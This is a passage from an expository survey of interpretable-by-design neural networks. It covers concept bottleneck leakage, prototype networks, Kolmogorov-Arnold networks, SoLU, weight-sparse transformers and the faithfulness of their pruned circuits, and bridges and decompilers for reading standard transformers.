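A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. For example, if two species both have curved beaks, a network could score "curved beak" at 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. A person would read both as "yes", but f could use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage, and both Mahinpei and colleagues and Havasi and colleagues showed that it can happen. One of Koh and colleagues' results fits this pattern. When they gave the knee concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

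Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, but on the bird dataset information about the species can still leak into the concepts. The original labels, one crowd worker's judgement per photograph, were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species by any means can then fill in all 112 concepts, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs aren't visible.

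In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels in CUB, the bird dataset, agreed with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Yet concept bottleneck models match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time or more, which they could hardly do by reporting only what each photograph shows.

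The researchers then trained classifiers on crowd workers' concept labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified 37.5% of the species. Their concept bottleneck model, trained on species-wide labels, identified 72.6%. The lower figure isn't a strict limit on what concepts alone can achieve, because the crowd workers made mistakes and yes-or-no labels omit details such as the shade of brown. But the gap is large enough that it raises the question of whether the model's concept scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

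To find out, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that scores each concept from a single patch of the image and then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores alone:

| What each concept score can depend on | Concepts right (%) | Species identified from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72 |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
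| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

With the 33-pixel patches, the scores carried about as much information about the species as the true concepts did. The information lost at this patch size seems to have come from elsewhere in the image. Some of the loss occurred because a very small patch can't show the shape of a wing, and the researchers warn that changing the patch size also changed the network in other ways.

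Concept embedding models, a popular variant, leak even more. They give each concept a list of numbers in addition to the score that the user sees, and f uses the lists. Saralajew and colleagues' version identified 76.9% of species, compared with 69.7% for a classifier given only the displayed scores. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person checking the scores could not have told why.

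Leakage isn't always a fault. Two species may differ in a way that none of the 112 concepts covers, and a network that uses this difference recognises birds better. Saralajew and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. But in the blackbird example, leakage undermines the correction. If the score for "red on wing" partly reflects the shape of the head, f has learned to use it as evidence about the head, so a person who changes the score after looking at the wing also changes f's evidence about the head.

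### Concepts for text

Someone has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data. This is feasible for knee X-rays because radiologists already use the ten concepts to assign the grade. No comparable list exists for text in general, so recent methods get their concepts from language models.

Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text and then fit a weighted sum to the labels. This takes several queries per text, and according to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024; ICLR 2025), the developers could therefore test it on only 250 texts per dataset. That paper instead builds the concepts into a layer of the language model, with one neuron for each. Its method is meant for large classification datasets and for generating text, which earlier concept bottlenecks couldn't do. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept variables in several layers,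 because many existing methods have only a single concept stage near the output. It also notes that many of these methods depend on a fixed list of concepts or on one that a language model proposed.

A language model can supply labels with little human effort, but then the meaning of "polite" or "sarcastic" depends on the judgement of another opaque network. A fixed list of concepts is also much easier to draw up for sorting news into topics than for generating text. The next word may depend on whether the subject is plural, whether a quotation is still open or who was holding the drink two sentences ago, and nobody can list all such facts in advance.

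Koh and colleagues discuss compensating for an incomplete list of concepts by letting some information pass from the input directly to the answer. They note that a person who corrects a concept can then no longer be sure of the effect, because the direct route may carry information about the same concept.

### Classifying by resemblance to training images

A prototype network needs no list of concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which learns to classify birds from photographs labelled only with the species. It picks out typical parts from its training images and classifies a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example explanation: the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a prototypical head of that species and its wing bars look like prototypical wing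 bars.

Internally, the network compares lists of numbers. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes, an ordinary image network first turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list z of D numbers in each cell. A prototype is another list, p, of the same length. The network compares the prototype with every cell using the squared distance

distance = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (z_D − p_D)²

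Similarity increases as the distance shrinks. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the remaining steps. The network multiplies the photograph's similarity to each prototype by a learned weight, adds up the results for each species and turns the totals into probabilities with softmax. If a photograph has a similarity of 3 to a sparrow's head and 2 to its wing bars, and both weights are 1, the total for that species is 5.

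Training makes a prototype viewable by moving it onto the nearest cell from a training image of the same species. The user then sees that piece of the training image and a heat map showing where the new photograph resembles it.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same image network without prototypes. They matched the accuracy of some of the best standard networks by combining several ProtoPNets, but this gives users several times as many prototypes to look at.

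Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet, stresses that the network actually uses the similarities to compute its answer, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. The explanation is faithful in that sense, but "looks like" can still mislead. Because the network is trained to name the species, it can treat two patches as similar for reasons that a person wouldn't notice. The heat map is also less precise than it appears. The network enlarges a 7 × 7 grid to cover the whole photograph, and in common image networks the numbers in one cell can depend on most of the image, so a bright spot on the head doesn't prove that the head was responsible.

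Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model allows a more direct test. Like ProtoPNet, it compares local parts of an image with learned lists of numbers and uses the best match, but each list stands for a concept. Each comparison depends only on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so the researchers could see what had matched. After the model was trained on species-wide labels, its best match for a concept about the body, wing or tail was usually on the head. Blurring the head lowered concept scores by 0.755 on average, compared with 0.135 for blurring another part. The network had learned to use the head for almost every concept because the head is the best clue to a bird's species.

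This tendency was much weaker when the researchers trained the model on labels for individual photographs. ProtoPNet is trained only on species labels, not labels for parts, so nothing in its training discourages the same shortcut. The experiment didn't include ProtoPNet, so it shows how such a mismatch can arise but not how often it does in prototype networks.

Later researchers have found problems with the prototypes themselves. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* uses a second method to explain ProtoPNet's learned prototypes, which brings post-hoc explanation back into a network meant to avoid it. Prototypes also tend to be repetitive, according to Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, and a user learns little more from five pictures of nearly the same head than from one.

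A prototype network needs a fixed set of classes and data whose parts a person can recognise on sight, such as photographs of birds. A text classifier could use passages from its training data as prototypes, but it would be harder to say how two passages are alike. The numbers a transformer computes for a word also depend on the words around it, so highlighting the word wouldn't show what the network had compared. For open-ended text, the network would have to treat every possible next token as a class with its own prototypes.

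### Curves in place of weights

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, suit problems in which the inputs are measured quantities, such as length and temperature. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded range, can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, turned this into a network. Instead of multiplying each input by a weight and putting the total through a fixed function such as ReLU, a KAN applies a learned curve to each input and adds up the results. With two layers, *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) writes it as

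f(x) = Σⱼ φ₂,ⱼ ( Σᵢ φ₁,ᵢⱼ(xᵢ) )

where every φ is a separate curve. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) gives the usual form of a curve:

φ(x) = w_b b(x) + w_s Σₖ cₖ Bₖ(x)

The function b is a fixed smooth curve, and each Bₖ is a small bump over one part of the input's range. Training adjusts the scaling factors w_b and w_s and the bump heights cₖ until the sum has the right shape.

The function exp(sin(πx) + y²) shows how readable the result can be. It needs only three curves. The first computes sin(πx), the second computes y², and the third computes the exponential of their sum.

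| x | y | First curve | Second curve | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If training finds this solution, a person can plot the curves, recognise a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential, and write down the formula. The curves may be stretched or shifted, but a reader can usually still recognise them. For example, the network can double the first two curves and still compute the same function if the third is exp(u/2), where u is the sum of the doubled curves.

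Other simple functions are harder to recognise. A KAN can only add, so it has to build a product from squares:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

For 3 and 4, this gives 24.5 − 12.5 = 12. The network needs six curves, four to compute x + y and x² + y² and two to combine the results. Each curve is a straight line or a parabola, and a reader has to work out that together they multiply x and y. A later version, KAN 2.0, added nodes that multiply, according to *SW-KAN* (2026).

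Liu and colleagues report that KANs were more accurate and interpretable than ordinary networks on small scientific tasks, and that KANs helped scientists rediscover laws in mathematics and physics. Small KANs matched or beat the accuracy of larger ordinary networks when fitting functions.

Outside such tasks, KANs have done less well. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks were consistently better on images and were also better on both audio datasets. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the KAN seemed to do better with equal parameters and the ordinary network with equal computation.

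The two conditions differ because a KAN does more arithmetic per parameter. *PowerMLP* (2024) reports more than 20 operations per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for an ordinary network, so with equal parameters the KAN does over ten times as much computation. In practice, KANs often have more parameters as well. On 12 structured datasets, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs needed about 16 times as many. They took over 30 seconds to train on every dataset, while the ordinary networks rarely took more than five.

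Neither kind of network is always larger, though. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster than the best ordinary network, but was slightly but consistently less accurate.

A KAN is readable only if its inputs already mean something and a few simple curves can express its target. The laws of physics often meet both conditions. Nobody knows of a simple function that gives the next word of a text, and the inputs are also a problem. Someone could replace the feed-forward part of a transformer with a KAN and plot every curve in it, but each curve would show how one number in the residual stream affects another, and those numbers usually have no meaning of their own.

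## Training whole language models with most weights set to zero

A language model must predict text of every kind, so nobody can list the relevant concepts in advance or write down the correct algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have still tried to make such models readable. They changed the network so that training favours neurons and connections with a clear function, then trained it to predict text as usual.

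### Neurons that suppress each other

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed a single function. In the feed-forward part of every layer, they replaced the usual non-linear function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of neuron values, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Large values survive, and the values around them shrink:

| Before | After (approximately) |
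|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons comes out at a quarter of its strength, which should discourage superposition.

The Anthropic researchers trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, along with standard models of the same sizes. They judged 60 neurons from each of ten models without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. A judge read the passages where the neuron fired most strongly and had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of them. In models with up to 40 layers, the judges found a rule for about 60% of the neurons, compared with about 35% in standard models. One neuron, for example, fired on the word "die" only in German text. In the 64-layer model the gain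 was much smaller, from 33% to 42%, and the researchers don't know why.

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like a standard model 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after it recovered the lost performance, but probably also allowed some superposition to return. Layer normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so dividing every number by ten doesn't change the output. When no strong feature is present, it can therefore restore a feature spread across many neurons that SoLU had almost erased.

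To check, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, far more of the weak responses had nothing to do with those words. The judges had looked only at strong responses before the normalisation, so they couldn't have noticed this. Elhage and colleagues warned that the hidden features might be even harder to study than those in a standard model. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest responses.

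### Keeping only the largest weights

A SoLU neuron still reads from every dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections. Their weight-sparse transformers roughly follow GPT-2's design, but in the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

After each ordinary training step, the researchers keep the largest entries in every weight matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the others to zero. If a matrix had six weights and could keep two, a step might look like this:

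| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the update | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
| After the cut | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because each training step still computes an update for it. If a later update moves the third weight to 0.35 while the second stays at −0.30, the third is kept and the second is set to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number over the first half of the run, or longer for the largest and sparsest models.

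Sparse weights also make the dimensions of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, less arbitrary. A standard transformer would work equally well with a rotated stream, but in a sparse model the rotation would replace zeros in the weight matrices with nonzero values. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading one concept over many of them would use up scarce connections.

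Two other choices help. At many points in the network, only the largest quarter of the values pass through and the others become zero. A separate table stores how strongly each token predicts each possible next token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning.

Most of the models have eight layers and read at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens of this code are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Predicting this code is a much broader task than sorting a list, but a narrower one than predicting English.

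### Searching for the smallest circuit

Even a sparse model is too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it must use a file's name to choose between opening the file for reading and for writing.

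Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, the researchers give every node a switch. If a switch is off, they freeze the node at its average activity over the training data. They leave the model's weights alone and train only the switches, to minimise

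(error on the task) + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c is the price of keeping a node. This method is called pruning. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer on a typical example. For each combination of model and task, they ran the search 256 times while tuning its settings.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Some of this difference is almost automatic, since ten channels feeding ten neurons have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only ten in a sparse one. Still, a person has to read the edges, so having fewer is useful even where the number of nodes is similar.

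Sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable, but making the model larger can recover some of the lost capability. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller, because the same number of connections could be spread across more neurons. More training data also improved the predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

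The researchers also tested readability in a second way. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off, so they tried replacing the activity of every node in a circuit with one of two values. This often worked, although the results were noisy, but it generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. Very sparse models have fewer connections to follow, but the strength of a node's activity may matter more in them.

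### How a model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. In the first layer's feed-forward block, one neuron detects whether the token at each position opens a string, and is positive for both `("` and `('`. Another identifies the type of quotation mark, and is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.

A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the final position is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to whichever token opened the string. With invented numbers and a query of 5, the code `print("hello` gives:

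| Token | Opens a string (key) | Kind of quote (value) | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.987 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The head passes on 0.987 × 1, or about 0.99, which makes `")` more likely. If the string had opened with `('`, the value would have been −1 and the head would have passed on about −0.99, making `')` more likely. A programmer could write the same algorithm in RASP with one `select` and one `aggregate`. The model learned this algorithm just by training to predict Python code, without being given a program or a separate string-closing task.

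Gao and colleagues also found that some of the nodes kept the same meaning outside this task, throughout the training data, but others didn't. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. They are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit from its connections alone, without first knowing the task.

### Predicting failures from a circuit

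In a harder task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit with three steps. First, the token `[` activates a few channels that detect brackets. An attention head in layer 2 then attends about equally to every position, so it outputs the average of the bracket detector over the whole text. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth. Finally, a head in layer 4 makes `]]` more likely if the average exceeds a threshold.

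Depth depends on how many brackets are still open, not on how common they are in the text, so this method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
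| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

The numbers are invented, but both kinds of trick caused mistakes when the researchers tried them on the model. They tested the long lists on the unpruned model, and its mistakes closely followed the activity of the channel that stores the average. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because a circuit that only reproduced the model's answers on the test examples would give no reason to expect these particular mistakes on new ones. The result for dense models is harder to interpret. They may also average over the text, but they could make mistakes on long lists for other reasons.

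The circuit is also less complete than it looks in the diagram. Gao and colleagues removed some components by hand because they seemed redundant, then rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted components have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

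The third circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. After the line `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When the name appears again later, a second head attends to that position and copies forward the information that the variable is a set. The induction circuit in standard transformers works similarly. Gao and colleagues describe their circuit as only partly interpretable.

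### Circuits that the original model doesn't use

Pruning changes the model it is meant to explain, so the nodes that aren't frozen might produce the right answers in a way the complete model never did. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that freezing nodes at their average isn't a perfect test of faithfulness. A stricter test would require the answer to stay the same whatever values the nodes outside the circuit took from their normal range, which they found much harder to achieve. But they argued that freezing nodes should usually damage a circuit's performance, so it was unlikely to make their circuits look better than they were.

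Drori (2026) found otherwise in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published on the forum LessWrong in February. As part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, he trained his own two-layer sparse models on simple English stories. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she".

He mostly confirmed the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of his three tasks, and two of them did on the third. He counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

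He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No story continues like this, so there was no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for it. Pruning still found one, with about 30 nodes, that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach similar accuracy.

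The circuits for real tasks had problems too. One circuit does not show how the complete model finds the name. In the complete model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no queries or keys, so the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its only remaining values are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere.

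Some nodes also represent different things in the pruned circuit and the complete model. One node separates questions from statements in its pruned circuit, but in the complete model its activity at the end of a sentence is unrelated to whether the sentence is a question. Another node is negative for female names in the pruned circuit and positive for male names in the complete model.

Drori's last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but in every example used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender:

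| Sentence | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged …" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged …" | him | her |

The complete model was right on 89% of sentences with opposite genders and 81% of sentences with the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on the original examples. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, which means they used the second rule. A researcher who ran the pruning only once could easily have got a readable circuit that used a different rule from the one the model mostly used.

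The final normalisation step may be part of the explanation. Suppose a node adds 1 in favour of the right word and the residual stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the node accounts for a tenth of the signal. If pruning removes most of the other nodes and the stream shrinks to 2, the same node accounts for half. When Drori held the scaling fixed at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They matched the complete model more closely for one sparse model but less closely for another, so normalisation can't be the whole problem.

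Drori says that his results show a flaw in the pruning and are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Unlike Gao and colleagues, who set nodes to their average, he set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. He now thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

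The criticism matters more for some of Gao and colleagues' findings than for others. They checked the string and bracket circuits by hand, and used the bracket circuit to correctly predict mistakes in the complete model. The sixteenfold reduction has less support, because it depends on what the pruning found in all 20 tasks. Removing a circuit ruins the complete model's performance on the task, but this shows only that the nodes matter. Drori's examples show that a node can matter to the complete model while doing a different job there than in the circuit.

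### Pruning against an adversary

A reply to Drori's post suggests how pruning can find a circuit for almost anything. In a large network, many nodes have opposing effects on the answer. Suppose three nodes add +1, +4 and −4 to the score for the right word. Pruning can remove the last two without changing the total, which makes the first look like a complete explanation. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it can also remove exactly those that lower the score of a chosen answer, even a nonsensical one.

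The commenter proposes pruning against an adversary. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and the adversary chooses which of the others to switch off to make the result as bad as possible. In the example, the adversary would switch off the +4 and leave the −4, giving a total of −3. The circuit would fail, so the search would have to include those two nodes as well. A milder version switches off a random selection of the other nodes each time.

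The adversary also needs limits, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's group had seen similar problems in a different method, and it makes the adversary use the same selection for a whole batch of examples. Neither the post nor the replies report how the circuits in sparse models perform under this test, so it isn't clear how much of the size advantage would remain.

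Post-hoc tools can fail in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a method that trains a more readable substitute for a model's feed-forward layers. In a toy network whose true circuit was known, the substitute gave the right outputs but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Small, accurate circuits from both sparse and standard models therefore need further checks.

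### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models. They removed each weight on its own, without pruning the rest of the model, and checked where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed.

For each weight, they collected the passages with the largest changes and gave them to a language model. The language model proposed up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied:

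recovery = 1 − (loss after restoring − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 normally and 2.3410 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule does not apply. If that lowers the loss to 2.3408, the recovery is 0.2, so the weight does little outside the rule. A rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75 and the second is at most 0.25. It also must not apply to more than half of all positions, since a rule that applied everywhere would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything about the weight.

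In one of Gao and colleagues' models, the rule about *import* and *from* recovered the whole effect of one weight, and restoring the weight elsewhere recovered none. Such clear cases were not the norm:

| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on the original text (%) | On one new sample (%) | Reliably, over ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
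| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a small standard model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models did better on every test, and the relative gap widened as the tests became stricter. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both learned from the same stories, whereas Python code may be easier to describe with short rules than the general text that Pythia learned from.

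The result looks more impressive on some tests than on others. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, gives 17–35% for the sparse models, which matches the test on one new sample. The later abstract gives 12–31%, and the strictest test gives 10–15%. The later title also uses "appear" instead of "are".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation. Their count includes the zeros, which make up 98–99% of the weights and are easy to explain because they do nothing. Of the nonzero weights, 85–90% have no rule that passes the strictest test. The researchers consider their figures a lower limit, since a short rule about nearby words can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model changed the rates by up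 to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Most depend on a single word, and few depend on words more than two or three positions away. None captures a condition such as "the text is inside an open string", although the string-closing circuit depends on that kind of information. A weight can have a simple local role in a circuit that spans a long stretch of text, so a list of explained weights does not explain the model.

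The rules could be quite informative about individual neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and judging by the rules, several of them respond to different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. A neuron in a dense model has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream, and each weight usually has too small an effect for a rule to describe much.

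In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons can describe a standard language model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the model's activity into simpler pieces. Single weights may therefore be a poor unit for comparing sparse and dense models, because a dense model could be much easier to read neuron by neuron. But the neurons in a sparse description can still have mixed meanings, so this finding doesn't make sparse training unnecessary.

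### Making the models larger

The sparse models are tiny compared with the language models people use. Gao and colleagues write that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable remains difficult. Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have therefore also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones through learned translations called bridges.

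SoLU is a useful comparison because it barely reduced performance and was tested on a model with about 50 billion parameters. But it was a smaller change than setting most weights to zero, and most of its benefit had disappeared at that size. The judges may have needed longer to recognise more sophisticated concepts, but the result shows that a method can work well in small models and much less well in a large one.

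Gao and colleagues say they hope to eventually train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied by asking how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as one for the goals and principles behind important decisions, which would presumably need far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

The paper doesn't give a firm answer. Its circuits describe single neurons and channels, so a complicated behaviour in a more capable model would produce an enormous diagram even if the method worked perfectly. Gao and colleagues expect that people would need other AI systems to help them read it. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case making the weights sparser wouldn't help.

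## Attempts to reach standard transformers

Sparse training produces new models but doesn't make existing ones easier to read. To explain a standard transformer, researchers need to connect its weights to a readable form. They have tried training a sparse model to mirror a dense one, translating trained weights into code, and fine-tuning trained models until parts of them are simple enough to follow.

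### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained. Both had four layers, so each attention or feed-forward part of one had a counterpart in the other. Before each of these eight parts, a bridge connected the two models' residual streams. Its encoder predicted the sparse model's stream by multiplying the dense model's stream by a matrix and keeping only the largest values. Its decoder predicted the dense stream by multiplying the sparse one by another matrix.

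The sparse model still learns to predict Python code, but three extra penalties tie it to the dense model. One is the translation error, summed over all the bridges:

Σ [ error(encoder(dense stream), sparse stream) + error(decoder(sparse stream), dense stream) ]

Each error is a squared difference, measured relative to the size of the stream.

The remaining two penalties come from mixed runs. In some runs, the dense model processes the text up to one of the bridges, the encoder translates its stream, and the sparse model does the rest. In others, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Training penalises any difference between the resulting probabilities and those the dense model produces on its own. This catches translations that get almost every number right but lose the small value that decides the next token. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every mixture of sparse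 and dense parts, but eight parts give 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so they use only those that switch between the models once.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one readable channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. Suppose a channel is at 2 when a string opens with a double quotation mark and at −2 when it opens with a single one. Going from double to single is a change of −4. If the bridge's weights for this channel are (0.5, −0.1, 0.3), the matching change in the dense model's stream is (−2, 0.4, −1.2). The researchers can add all of this change or only a fraction of it. (They also correct for the different sizes of the two streams.)

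They first tried this on the task of closing strings, using a channel just before the last attention layer that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. The dense model read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. As the researchers added more of the change, the model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The other test used `while True`, which needs a colon after it, and `return True`, which needs a new line. Gao and colleagues bridged a second sparse model to the same dense model and picked a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. They gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than for quotation marks. They take this to mean that the change only partly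 altered the dense model's information about whether the line needs a colon.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They wrote 20 tasks but report steering on only two, and they chose the channel for each by hand. The dense model was small and trained only on code.

Even a strong steering effect leaves much of the dense model unexplained. It shows that moving the stream in a certain direction changes the answer, but the bridges compare the two models only between their parts. Inside a part, the sparse model might use one neuron to detect the quotation mark while the dense model uses hundreds, and the steering test would give the same result.

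The code released with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* can train bridges, which Gao and colleagues' release could not, so other researchers can now repeat the experiment. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a large model only on a narrow kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, because covering everything the model can do would take far too much computation.

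### Learning to decompile from compiled models

Bridges still leave the reader with a circuit to interpret. Decompilation aims to turn a network's weights directly into a program.

In an early attempt, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a network to translate the weights back into code. They adapted the network's design from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, replacing the audio input with weight matrices.

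On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the code exactly 26% of the time. Its output was correct 73% of the time when programs that differed from the originals but did the same thing are included. In one such pair, one version took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative numbers with zero. Both gave the same result because the number was a count and so was never negative.

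Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler only on compiled weights, and they acknowledge that trained weights look very different. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile. They proposed trying compressed Tracr models next, since those contain some trained weights. But such a decompiler has to be trained on networks whose programs are already known, and there is hardly any such data for normally trained transformers.

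### Rewriting trained weights as an exact program

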